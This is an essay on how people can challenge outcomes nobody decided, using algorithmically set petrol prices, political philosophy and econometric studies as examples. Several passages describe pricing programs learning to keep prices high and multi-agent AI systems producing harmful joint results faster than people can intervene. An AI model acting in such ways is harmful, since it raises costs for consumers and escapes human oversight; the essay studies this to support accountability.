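# Challenging outcomes that no one decided: markets, automated processes and systems of AI agents

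## What it means to challenge an outcome, and why a decision is usually assumed

To challenge an outcome is to demand that someone with the power to act on it justify, review, change or reverse it. Political theorists and lawyers call this contestation. An arrangement is contestable if people always have a way to make such a demand and the demand can make a difference. Someone who appeals against a tax bill is contesting it, and so is a neighbour who challenges a planning permit in court. In both cases, they are challenging a decision that somebody made.

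Many outcomes that matter to people do not start with a decision. Petrol costs more in one town than in the next. Share prices collapse in an afternoon. Every employer in a trade rejects the same applicant, or people slowly lose influence over the institutions they live under, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment. Such outcomes can result from many people, firms and machines acting at once, without any of them choosing the result. It is unclear whether anyone can challenge an outcome like that, because the usual procedures for doing so rely on a decision at almost every step.

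### The parts of an ordinary appeal

The UK government's guidance, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, sets out what a person can do after being refused a benefit. The claimant normally has one month from the date on the decision letter to ask for a "mandatory reconsideration", in which the same office looks at its decision again. The office then sends a notice which, according to the guidance, explains the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. A claimant who still disagrees usually has another month to appeal to a tribunal independent of government, where a judge listens to both sides. If the tribunal gets the law wrong, the claimant can appeal further.

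American law has similar steps, partly because of the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents had sued over welfare payments that officials had stopped or were about to stop. The city let recipients protest in writing to a higher official, but they could not appear in person or question witnesses until after the money had stopped. The Court held that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping payments, though not a full trial. It required timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to speak and to confront adverse witnesses, and a decision-maker who explained the reasons and evidence for the decision and had not helped make the determination under review.

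Both procedures have the same elements. A decision-maker, here the benefits office, makes its decision at a specific moment, which starts the one-month time limit. The office has reasons, which the claimant can dispute, and a record of the evidence, which the claimant can correct. The letter names the person affected. A reviewer can reverse the decision, and the payments then start.

Writers on artificial intelligence have mostly kept this list. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes an influential model, by Lyons and colleagues, of how people should be able to challenge an AI system. The model starts with an individual decision by the system, followed by notice of the decision, notice of the right to contest it, an explanation, a way to trigger a review, and the review itself. This suits a program that refuses loans, but when there is no individual decision,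 there is nothing to give notice of, contest, explain or review.

Accountability in general also assumes a responsible actor. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. If no actor can fill the role, the relationship has, in their words, "nothing to attach to", and no amount of effort will help until the arrangement changes. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and says that every accountability framework in history, from Roman tort law onwards, has assumed that each consequential outcome has at least one identifiable responsible agent. This is too sweeping, because a legal limit on air pollution applies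 to the air regardless of who polluted it, but it is a fair description of appeals.

People protest about more than appeals procedures can address. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found campaigns against the design of AI systems, the institutions that buy and oversee them, and particular outputs. Public-interest groups ran some of these campaigns on behalf of whole populations, where the harm was diffuse and hard to attribute. Participants in the research for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), which deals with AI in the public sector, thought that individual challenges mainly serve individual interests. They saw more promise in contesting patterns of decisions together, for instance through class actions, but thought this route had not been explored enough in the EU. It also assumes that there are decisions to contest.

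### Five filling stations

Suppose a town has five filling stations, each with a different owner. Each owner runs a separate pricing program and has lawfully instructed it to earn more. The owners have not spoken to one another. When they set prices by hand, petrol sold for about 1.60 euros a litre. Some months after the programs took over, the price settled at 1.75.

The programs might arrive at a price of 1.75 by trial and error. One program tries a price cut to win customers, and the other four match it within minutes. Its station sells about as much petrol as before and makes less on each litre. After enough failed cuts, the program stops trying them. It also tries small rises and keeps the ones that the others follow. The price climbs until a further rise would send too many drivers to the next town. No owner chose that price, and no program had it as a target.

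The example has a real counterpart in German filling stations, which the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied as the stations adopted pricing software. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022) reports that in markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted the software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) puts that rise at 28% and adds that stations with a local monopoly did not change their prices. So the rise in margins came from two programs responding to each other, rather than from the software alone. The size of the effect in other markets is still disputed.

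The 1.75 is an emergent outcome, meaning a result of many interacting choices or processes that none of those involved chose as such. In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, wrote of institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The definition says "as such" because every owner chose to install a program, and may be pleased with 1.75, but none of them chose that figure. If the five had agreed on it, it would be a decision, and they would be a cartel. If they had all bought one program from a supplier who had tuned it to keep prices high, the supplier would have made the decision.

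Engineers often use "emergent" in a slightly different sense. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) reserves the word for behaviour of a whole system that arises through interaction and that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. For someone with a complaint, it doesn't matter whether the outcome was predictable. An economist who knew the five programs might have predicted 1.75 to the cent, even though nobody had chosen it.

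Suppose a driver now tries to appeal against the price as a claimant would appeal against a refusal. Any of the five firms could be named as the decision-maker, but each can truthfully reply that it only ever set its own price. The price crept up over months, so there was no moment of decision. Each program's log may record a reason for each of its price changes, namely what the other four were charging, but no log contains a reason why the town should pay 1.75. The record is also split among the five firms. Many people are affected, though each loses only a little, 6 euros on a 40-litre tank. Perhaps a competition authority with powers over all five firms could review the price, but it would have no decision to set aside. If it ordered one station back to 1.60, the others might lower their prices for a while and then raise them again once the order lapsed.

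### Authors and editors

Two terms from the political philosopher Philip Pettit fit the driver's position. In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) argued that democracy gives people two kinds of control over government. They have authorial control when they act together in elections, as an author does, to choose who will govern and on what programme. But an elected government may still favour a majority at everyone else's expense, or let insiders slip their own interests into policy. So people also need editorial control, which means being able to act singly or in groups, as an editor does, to question what others have written and get it amended or struck out.

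Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors, whose power goes beyond the corrections they make. Editors sometimes reject or rewrite an article, but more often writers who expect trouble censor themselves beforehand. An editor who lets an article through untouched still shares responsibility for it, because he or she could have stopped it. In the same way, citizens with working courts, tribunals and newspapers have some control even over laws that none of them ever contests.

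Editorial control is attractive wherever people cannot decide an outcome together. The drivers of a town cannot jointly set the price of petrol, and the users of a currency cannot jointly set the rate of inflation. Objecting to a price is much easier, because drivers need not agree on the right one or all act at once. A single driver can object, and so can a body acting on drivers' behalf. Pettit (2024), in *Democracy*, counts independent campaign groups, inspectorates and citizens' assemblies among the proxies through which people contest what governments do.

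The difficulty is that an editor needs a text that someone has written. Pettit developed the distinction for governments, which do produce such texts, and he worries much less about markets. His case against government by referendum suggests that the difficulty is a deep one. Suppose three people decide each of three connected questions by majority vote. Pettit uses letters for the propositions, but here they concern a flood wall.

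| Voter | The river floods too often | If it does, the town should build a wall | The town should build a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter's views are consistent, but the majority holds that the river floods too often, that if it does the town should build a wall, and that the town should not build a wall. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can rule out such results if it works for every combination of individual views and treats all voters and all questions even-handedly. Pettit considers this a strong objection to government by referendum. A resident who wants the wall can argue with A or B, but not with the result, because it does not rest on anyone's reasons. A people that ruled itself this way would be "as capricious as the wind and the weather".

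The pump price is in the same position as a referendum result, or a worse one. Each program's price makes sense given the other four, but there is no reasoning behind the overall level they produce together. A referendum at least has officials who count the votes and could run it again.

Pettit's remedy for referendums is to let representatives decide, since an organised body can notice that its judgments conflict and do something about it. He also notes that editors issue guidelines in advance as well as working on finished articles, and he calls the political equivalent proactive contestation. A newspaper's limit of 800 words, for example, applies whoever writes the article. A limit on a price, or on how fast it may move, could perhaps work even when nobody decided the price. But Pettit's own examples, such as constitutional rights, constrain a government, so there is still somebody to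 obey them.

### Blame, compensation and change

A driver who is angry about a price of 1.75 may want to blame someone, to be compensated, or to change the outcome, and these aims are easy to confuse. Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong, usually because they intended the harm or were careless about it. Compensating someone means making up for their loss, which requires a measure of the loss and a source of money. Changing the outcome means lowering the price from now on, which requires someone who is able to lower it and who may have had no part in raising it.

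One of these demands can be met without the others. A fine on all five owners might satisfy a wish for punishment but leave the price at 1.75. A refund of 6 euros a tank would repay the drivers for last month, but they would pay 1.75 again next month. A new station with low prices might end the high prices without anyone admitting fault or paying anything back. Benefit appeals routinely separate the demands. Under the rules that the Supreme Court described in *Goldberg*, recipients who won their hearing after losing their payments got back all the money wrongly withheld, and nobody had to show that the caseworker had behaved badly.

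When a court requires fault, the demands become hard to separate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that legal liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user of an AI system intended a harm or ought to have expected it, neither may be liable. A driver who sued for damages could lose on that ground, and the judgment would not settle whether a price of 1.75 is acceptable or whether anybody could lower it. Philosophers face a similar problem. In *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, a defence of the political theorist Iris Marion Young's work, Guljar (2026) argues that blame does not fit harms caused by social structures, because they have no identifiable perpetrator, but finds it intolerable that such harms should go unanswered. The problem is somewhat easier to resolve once we ask which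 response is missing, since it may be possible to lower the pump price even if nobody can be punished for it.

### AI agents and the order of the task

Outcomes of this kind are likely to become more common as firms and individuals hand work to AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or messages to other agents. Hammond and colleagues expect competition to push organisations towards agents that act and adapt without waiting for a human, and as agents multiply they will meet more often. Agents that each serve their own users faithfully can still produce a disastrous result together. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, add that a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than people can step in, and that many copies of one design may all make the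 same mistake. Some failures have no single point of origin and are beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls. Much of this is still a forecast. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, although agents working for different people did interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Agents already interact more on open platforms. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites press reports of 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and warns that harm arising on such a platform may not be traceable to any one person's choices.

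Anyone who wants to challenge the price of 1.75 has to take several steps, in roughly this order. The driver first needs a ground of complaint, since a high price that nobody chose may be a misfortune rather than a wrong. The driver must then prove that the programs' interaction, not the cost of crude oil, raised the price. Next, the driver must find somebody with both the power to change it and a duty to answer, and choose a route, such as a lawsuit, a review of the whole market or a legal limit on the outcome itself. Someone then has to stop or reverse the outcome, which is much harder in a market where prices change in milliseconds than at a petrol pump. People who build systems of agents can make all of this easier or nearly impossible through what they log and which controls they leave to humans. If the price does change, someone still has to establish whether the challenge caused the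 change.

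## Whether an outcome nobody decided can be a ground of complaint

A loss is not enough for a complaint. A driver who pays 1.75 euros a litre is worse off than before, but so is a farmer after a dry summer. The driver also has to explain why other people ought to justify the loss or change whatever caused it. Philosophers disagree about whether an outcome that nobody chose can meet this condition. Some would let the driver object to the price itself. Others would allow an objection only to the rules under which the five stations trade, and still others would say the real problem is that the town has no joint control over the matter.

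### Hayek on results that no one intended

The economist Friedrich Hayek, who won a Nobel Prize in 1974, spent six decades studying orders that nobody designed, such as languages and markets. He also argued that social justice is a mirage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek*, his target was any standard of justice that judges how goods end up distributed, as opposed to the procedures by which people came to have them. His argument has four steps:

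1. Only people's actions, and the rules that govern them, can be just or unjust.
2. Market prices and incomes result from the choices of a great many people, none of whom intended or foresaw the overall result.
3. So nobody has done the overall result to anyone.
4. So the result is neither just nor unjust, however unwelcome it may be.

Hayek wrote that "there can be no distributive justice where no one distributes." The encyclopedia illustrates the point with a child born with a cleft palate. Deliberately inflicting one on a child would be monstrous, and repairing one is good, but a child born with one has not suffered an injustice.

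The conclusion still leaves the rules open to judgment. Hayek thought that a just rule must be able to apply to everybody, and he accepted that legislators sometimes need to step in, provided they aim to make things better rather than fairer. So on his view the driver cannot call 1.75 an unjust price, but can call the law on pricing software a bad one and ask for a different law, as long as it binds all sellers alike and does not dictate the price of petrol.

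Critics reply that nobody can plead ignorance of the result forever. Even if no one foresaw the first rise to 1.75, a government that has read an economist's published measurements of it knows roughly what its rules on pricing programs will do. If it could change those rules and doesn't, it is choosing to keep them. Keeping a rule is something people do, so by Hayek's own first step it can be just or unjust. The American philosopher John Rawls made a related point about natural facts. He thought that nobody is wronged by being born into a particular position in society, but that institutions can deal with that fact justly or unjustly.

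A follower of Hayek can answer that a government that helped drivers would not be correcting an injustice, just as surgeons are not when they repair a cleft palate. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because children are born with cleft palates whatever the law says, whereas property and contract law help to produce prices. A better answer is that the government can foresee effects only in general terms. It may know that drivers will pay more without knowing which of them will suffer, and it can't be sure what else would happen if it intervened. That is a good reason for caution about remedies, but it does much less to excuse the government. A council that takes down the railing on a cliff path is still responsible when someone falls, even though it couldn't know who that would be.

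Intention is also an odd test of whether justice applies to a result. The same encyclopedia entry describes bills thousands of pages long that no legislator has read in full and nobody intends as a whole. If a result had to be intended as a whole to be just or unjust, these statutes could be neither. People still call them unjust, because a legislature adopted them and could repeal them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doubts that the absence of a distributor was Hayek's real concern. If I wreck your car by accident, nobody has distributed the damage, yet Hayek would have to agree that what happens next can be just or unjust. On this reading, he feared giving officials the power to correct whatever the market had failed to reward properly. He thought that for thousands of years talk of justice had tended to turn into talk of the just price, and prices were the last thing he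 wanted officials to change, because people can respond to a price without knowing what moved it. When the price of tin rises, for example, buyers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

This is a strong argument against fixing the price of tin, but a weaker defence of the 1.75 price. Drivers who respond to that price are responding to the scarcity of petrol and also to what five programs have learned about one another. Hayek also relied on sellers losing customers when they charge too much, which no longer happens in the town. So there is a case against the town's rules even on his terms.

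### Pettit on the market as an environment

Philip Pettit shares part of this picture of markets, although he expects far more of the state. The central complaint in his political philosophy is domination, which means being subject to a power of interference that one does not control, whether or not anyone uses it. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives a milder example, an employee whose boss could fire them for speaking out about politics. Even if the boss lets them say what they like at election time, they are speaking by permission. Pettit defines interference as removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

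In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), Pettit considered whether a whole system of property could dominate people in this way. He concluded that it does not if it is the unintended effect of people adjusting to one another. Such a system resembles a feature of the natural environment, such as a mountain range that limits where people can go. It can reduce the range of people's freedom, and it "may warrant complaint" for that reason, but it does not subject anyone to another's will.

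This leaves room for a mild challenge to the result. Villagers who complain about flooding are asking for a flood wall and need not accuse anyone of causing the flood. Similarly, poor people can ask the state to widen their options without showing that the rich dominate them.

The comparison with nature assumes that the regime is an unintended effect and that government is not continually creating it. Pettit's wider view of markets also assumes competition. Bryan (2022) points out in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that Pettit treats free exchange under competitive conditions as a model case of non-domination, because people who dislike one offer can easily go elsewhere and no single trader can impose a price.

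Competition has plainly weakened at the five filling stations, where a driver who leaves one finds the same price at the other four, but this does not mean that anyone dominates the driver. Pettit still requires an actual agent, either a person or an organised group, that is aware of its power. It is not enough that people might band together against you. But he allows that a loose crowd can qualify. When you walk into a café full of hostile racists, they dominate you as a group if each knows that the others would back him up in taunting you or ordering you out.

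The five owners fail this test at first, since none of them knows how the programs respond to one another. But if after a year they all understood that the programs will match any rise and punish any cut, and each knew that the others understood it too, they would look more like the customers in the café, even if they had never communicated. On this reading of Pettit, which he does not apply to pricing, the owners could charge 1.75 in March without dominating anyone, and perhaps dominate drivers by charging the same price in December.

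The assumption about government is even weaker. Libertarians tend to see ownership as a natural relationship that the law later protects. An essay on the website openDemocracy contrasts this with the republican view, on which owning something "presupposes law, if only the inchoate law of informal custom". If that is right, legislatures and courts may be constantly remaking the property regime by deciding what owners may do with their property and enforcing those decisions. The regime would then be something that people maintain, even though it developed piecemeal.

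If government does continually create the regime, Pettit's theory supports a much stronger complaint. The state is an agent with the power to interfere, and it dominates people unless they control how it uses that power, partly through what he calls editorial control. The complaint would go to the state and would be about the rules. This is close to the reply to Hayek, though it starts from a different point. It is also more useful to the driver, because a legislature can receive a complaint and act on it.

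### Whether a structure can dominate

Other republican philosophers disagree with Pettit and think that a person can be unfree without having a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces one of their arguments to the American labour movement of the nineteenth century. The argument concerns a worker with no savings who has not yet applied for a job. She will have to work for somebody, and whoever hires her will have power over her. No employer has that power yet, but she is already unable to refuse work, so her lack of freedom cannot consist in her relationship with any particular employer.

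Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, concludes that institutions themselves dominate people, as the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. On this view, the complaint is against the rules, which explains why a kinder boss would not resolve it.

Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A mugger in a park points a gun at you. Pettit counts this as domination, but Gädeke says it depends on the society. If the police would arrest the mugger and the courts would convict him, he is dangerous but does not dominate you, because his power is a matter of luck and will end when somebody turns up. But if people in this society shrug when men mug women, his power over a woman no longer depends on the circumstances, because countless other people support it by treating what he does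 as normal.

Gädeke then considers a case without the mugger. A woman in such a society might live and work only with other women, so that no man is in a position to interfere with her. She still meets norms, in advertisements and casual remarks on the street, that assign her a lower standing and that she has no say in interpreting. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. For Pettit, this woman is at risk of domination but not yet dominated. Gädeke thinks this misses a harm she already suffers, namely that nobody treats her as a person with a say over the norms she lives under.

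Gädeke does not think the system has any power beyond that of the people in it. Not every shared practice dominates people, either. Language constrains everyone who speaks it, but usually all speakers can help to change it, and it does not systematically raise some people's standing by lowering others'. This gives a fairly usable test for domination. The pump price probably does not count, since all drivers pay 1.75 and nobody loses standing by paying. A pattern of rejections by many employers could count, even though no employer decided on the pattern, if the rejections followed a norm that marked one group as inferior.

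People who complain in such a case object to the norms and demand a say in them. *Who Should Fight Domination?*, also by Gädeke, argues that everyone who keeps the structure going, including the people it harms, shares a political responsibility to undermine it. This responsibility differs from a person's moral responsibility for how they act within the structure.

Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, agrees that domination can be structural but denies that structures themselves dominate. In one of his examples, a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. If anyone could have fallen in, this is a matter between the two of them. If a third party pushes women, and only women, into pits, the man's power over her is structural. Vrousalis calls the third party a regulator, a term that covers any person, role or norm that upholds one side's power over the other,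 as a cathedral's roof lets its walls support each other. On his view, the man dominates the woman, and the structure only upholds his power to do so.

On this view, owners under capitalism dominate workers, while the state and various norms keep that relationship in place. The owners need not act together or share any intention. A challenger can object both to the owners' power and to the rules that sustain it, and can name someone in each case. But Vrousalis does not count everyone who contributes as a regulator. Someone who trips over a wire and accidentally causes the death of a feminist leader has helped patriarchy to survive, but tripping does not express or uphold the power of men over women. Similarly, the drivers who buy petrol at 1.75 help to sustain the price, but it would be strange to accuse them of upholding it.

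The boldest claim, which the political theorist William Clare Roberts finds in Karl Marx, is that markets dominate everyone, including owners. Producers who would rather make something else, or make it differently, must do what pays best or lose their business to those who do. They are subject to the combined preferences of strangers, none of whom has to give reasons. Like a tyrant, the market is closed to contestation. A producer can offer something cheaper or better, but that is a move within the market and doesn't weaken its power over people.

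*Slavery with extra steps* (2024) argues that Pettit's own theory can accommodate this. Pettit uses the term "discursive control" for, roughly, a person's ability to deal with others through reasons that they must take seriously. Masters deny this to slaves, and the paper finds a similar harm in market relations, though it arises in a different way. If so, the driver's complaint is partly that nobody has to discuss the price. The driver lacks joint control, and a cut to 1.60 would not resolve that if the new price came about in the same unaccountable way.

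In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, Cordelli (2025) criticizes the view that markets can dominate people. If domination means being subject to an arbitrary will, markets cannot dominate, because they have no will. If it means being subject to any uncontrolled power, hurricanes dominate too. Defenders of the view could require, as Gädeke does, that the power create unequal status, but then a price that everyone faces alike would not count as domination.

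Cordelli also challenges Bryan's view that workers are dominated because they depend on other people's cooperation to make a living, on terms that ignore their needs. By that standard, she says, a New York landlord who lives off rents is dominated too, since the landlord's income depends on investors and markets that she cannot force to serve her interests.

This seems right as a criticism of the word "domination", which people normally use to accuse somebody. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people may complain about a market because, unlike a hurricane, a market has rules that legislatures can change, at least to some extent. Cordelli accepts that people made the market and that those with a responsibility to relieve the harm may act unjustly if they fail to do so, but she denies that this makes the market itself unjust.

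### Young on injustice without a wrongdoer

The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that an outcome could be unjust even if nobody dominated or wronged the person who suffered it. In her book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping centre. A developer buys the run-down city building where Sandy rents a flat and plans to convert it, so she has to leave. She spends over three hours a day on buses, so she looks for somewhere nearer her work, but flats in the suburbs cost too much. The places she can afford are too far from work to reach without a car, so she spends her savings on one. Then she finds a small flat within reach, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She can't pay it because she spent her savings on the car, and she and her children may become homeless.

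In Young's telling, everyone Sandy meets behaves lawfully and mostly decently. The developer is improving a decaying building, and the landlord asks for a normal deposit. Young does not blame Sandy either, since each of her choices was sensible when she made it. Nor does Young put Sandy's situation down to plain bad luck, because the way a city's housing, transport and jobs fit together leaves many people vulnerable to losing their homes and gives others wider choices and good returns. Young calls this structural injustice, which exists when social processes systematically threaten many people with domination or deprivation while opening up opportunities to others.

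Young can therefore accept Hayek's claim that nobody intended the result and still reject his conclusion. Sandy's situation is unjust because people produce it together, through processes they could alter together. Young's test also requires more than hardship. A rise of 15 cents a litre is not in itself a structural injustice, but it might become part of one for someone in Sandy's position, who had to buy a car to find a home and must now fill it to get to work.

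Young distinguishes liability from the responsibility people bear for structural injustice. Liability, which courts and angry neighbours usually want, is backward-looking and falls on whoever caused a harm and was at fault. Responsibility for structural injustice is forward-looking. Everyone who takes part in the processes that produce it shares a duty to change them, even if they have done nothing blameworthy, and they can carry out this duty only by acting with others. How much each should do depends on their power over the processes, how much they benefit, how strong an interest they have in change, and whether they already belong to a group that can act. Tenants therefore have duties as well as landlords, partly because tenants have the most to gain from change.

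This permits a challenge to the result, since Sandy's homelessness is itself the evidence that something is unjust, and a demand to change the rules and habits behind it. It does not by itself give her anyone to sue. Young wanted to keep blame out of the matter because it makes people defensive. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in a foreword to the book, raised a difficulty with this. If someone has a duty to help change the housing system and does nothing for ten years, it is hard to see why they are not at fault for those ten years. Nussbaum's point seems correct, and it makes Young's position stronger. Forward-looking responsibility can turn into ordinary blame once people know what they ought to do and have had time to do it.

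### Cordelli on losing control of the future

All these positions treat the complaint as a response to something past or present. Cordelli thinks that the deepest problem with capitalism comes earlier, when investors decide what to build. To keep going, a factory needs workers, machines and investors who expect it to make a profit. In the early 1980s the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation. Potential investors in manufacturing held on to their money, many factories closed, and the industrial Midwest and its neighbours lost two million jobs. The plants could still make things and the workers were still willing, but investors' expectations had changed.

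Cordelli points out that capitalism takes investment decisions out of politics, although they settle which jobs will exist, where they will be, and whether green energy will replace oil. It also leaves these decisions uncoordinated. Investors ask what other investors will think profitable more than what would be useful, and those other investors are guessing in the same way. Citizens therefore cannot see the resulting society as something they made together, or as a reflection of what they value. Cordelli calls this alienation and thinks it affects everyone, including people the system has made rich.

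Cordelli tests the idea by imagining a machine that makes the big decisions in your life, such as which career to follow and whether to have children. The machine is reliable, its reasons are transparent, and you could reasonably endorse every decision it makes. She argues that something is still wrong, because you have no part in shaping your life and cannot regard it as your own. Having once agreed to the arrangement would not help much, since the decisions would still not be yours as the years passed.

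Cordelli does not discuss whether a right to appeal the machine's decisions would be enough for freedom, but her reasoning suggests that it would not. Suppose you could reject any decision and the machine would then propose another. You would be safer, and the machine might learn to avoid proposals you were likely to reject, just as Pettit's newspaper writers censor themselves before an editor sees their work. But you would never initiate a decision yourself. Cordelli thinks that freedom includes creating new options as well as refusing bad ones, so people would need something closer to authorial control than a power to object afterwards.

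This complaint is more demanding than the driver's, and it fits some outcomes better than others. Few people need to see the price of petrol as an expression of their collective will, and most would be content with a fair price and a way to object to an unfair one. The complaint is stronger for decisions that shape a region for decades, when an objection may come too late to restore the choices people once had. Even there, voting on investment might not end the alienation, because a citizen whose side loses every vote may feel no more involved in the result than one who watches the stock market.

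Cordelli challenges the lack of joint control, which neither compensation nor better regulation of private investors would fix. She wants citizens to plan investment democratically, through affected communities, collectively managed enterprises and other decentralised bodies that coordinate with one another. Hayek objected that planners cannot obtain the knowledge that markets bring together. Cordelli points to models of participatory planning that keep markets for exchanging goods, so that planners can still learn from them, but she leaves open whether such a system would work.

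## Showing that there is an outcome to challenge

Whether the driver objects to the price, the rules behind it or the town's lack of control over it, someone has to show that the programs had the effect the driver thinks they had. Nobody can show this from the five firms' separate logs, because the joint effect is the difference between the town as it is and the town as it would have been without the programs. Nobody can observe the town without the programs, so an economist has to use data from other places and times to estimate what it would look like.

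### What the programs added to the price

The pump price is a poor measure of the programs' effect, because it also moves with the cost of crude oil and with fuel tax. Suppose the price rose from 1.60 to 1.75 euros a litre, and oil and tax accounted for 12 cents of that. The stations' margin, what they keep after paying for the fuel and the tax, then rose by only 3 cents, from 8 to 11, so the programs did not cause most of the increase that angered the driver.

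The 3 cents also need a baseline, a state of affairs to compare them with. Last year's margin is the simplest one, but margins might have risen anyway, for instance to cover higher wages. Similar towns where people still set prices by hand offer a better baseline, because their stations faced the same wages and the same oil market. Here are some invented figures, in cents per litre:

| Towns | Margin before | Margin after | Change |
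|---|---|---|---|
| All stations use programs | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| No station uses a program | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Some stations use programs | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

The change with programs minus the change without them is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 cents. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. On a 40-litre tank the effect is 1 euro, much less than the 6 euros the driver set out to complain about.

Lemus and Luco (2020) used the same method on real filling stations after Chile's government limited how fast wholesale fuel prices could change. They compared Chilean stations with French ones, after checking that margins in the two countries had previously moved together. Chilean margins fell by about 45% relative to French margins. But French margins rose in the same period, so the 45% estimate is right only if Chilean margins would also have risen without the limit.

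The driver's 2.5 cents could be wrong for similar reasons. Margins in the program towns may already have been climbing faster before anyone installed a program. The owners who bought the software may be more ambitious, and would have found another way to earn more without it. Or something else may have changed in only one group of towns. *The Effects of Competition in the Retail Gasoline Industry*, a study of stations across California, found that when a new station opened, its neighbours immediately cut their prices by 7% of their estimated markup. On a margin of 8 cents, that is about half a cent. If a new station had opened in every comparison town and in none of the program towns, it could account for about a fifth of the effect.

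The estimate can be too low if drivers go to a neighbouring comparison town for petrol, because this gives the stations there a reason to raise their own margins, which narrows the gap between the groups. With only three or four towns in each group, chance alone might also produce a gap of 2.5 cents. An economist can check for some of these problems by leaving out neighbouring towns, or by repeating the analysis as if the programs had arrived a year earlier. If the method finds an "effect" in that year as well, something other than the programs is contributing to the gap.

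Some litigants already try to rule out other causes. *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a 2026 lawsuit over pricing software at Californian filling stations. The plaintiffs allege that market forces such as the conflict with Iran cannot explain the higher prices. They could support that claim by comparing these stations with others that bought fuel in the same market but did not use the software.

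Even a sound estimate of 2.5 cents does not establish a joint outcome. A program might be better than an owner at detecting when drivers will pay more, in which case each station would earn more whatever its rivals did. If each program raised margins by itself, towns where only some stations use programs should have part of the increase, but the last row of the table shows none there. Towns with a single station offer another check, because a program there has no rival to interact with.

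### The German filling stations

The German study of pricing software mentioned earlier had data that no driver could collect. Since 2013, German filling stations have had to report every price change to a public authority as it happens. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used prices for every station in the country from 2016 to 2018. They did not know which stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

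That left the problem of the ambitious owner. A manager who buys software may also be good at other things that raise margins. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, as a sign that its head office was supporting the software. Head office support makes adoption more likely but should have little to do with the talents of one local manager or the prospects of one street. Economists call such a factor an instrument. Their results were:

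| Stations or markets | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations | up 0.8 cents a litre, about 9% |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | no significant change |
| Adopters with competitors | up 0.9 cents |
| Two-station markets where one adopted | no change |
| Two-station markets where both adopted | up 3.2 cents, about 38% |

The last two rows are comparisons with markets where neither station adopted. The journal version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), extends the pattern to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

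The timing also suggests that the programs were learning from each other. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then each station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Software that only predicted demand better would probably have raised margins sooner, and would have raised them at stations without competitors too.

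The estimates have changed as the research has been revised. A later summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), describes a revised method that uses four signs of adoption instead of three. It identified only about 20% of stations as adopters and found that margins rose by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where everyone had adopted. Neither figure matches the 28% given earlier for two-station markets. A challenger should therefore rely less on any one percentage than on the finding that margins rise only when all the competitors adopt, which has held in every revision.

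The evidence also has a gap that matters a great deal for a complaint about an outcome nobody chose. Clark and Ershov point out that the researchers could not see which software each station used. If two neighbouring stations used different programs, the higher margin probably emerged without anyone deciding on it, but if they used the same one, its supplier may have decided on that margin. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to carry out a census of the software to find out which stations share a program.

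### Pricing programs in the laboratory

An experimenter can observe things that an economist studying a real town has to guess. Because the experimenter writes the rules of the market, they can calculate the competitive price. They can also run the same market many times with one thing changed.

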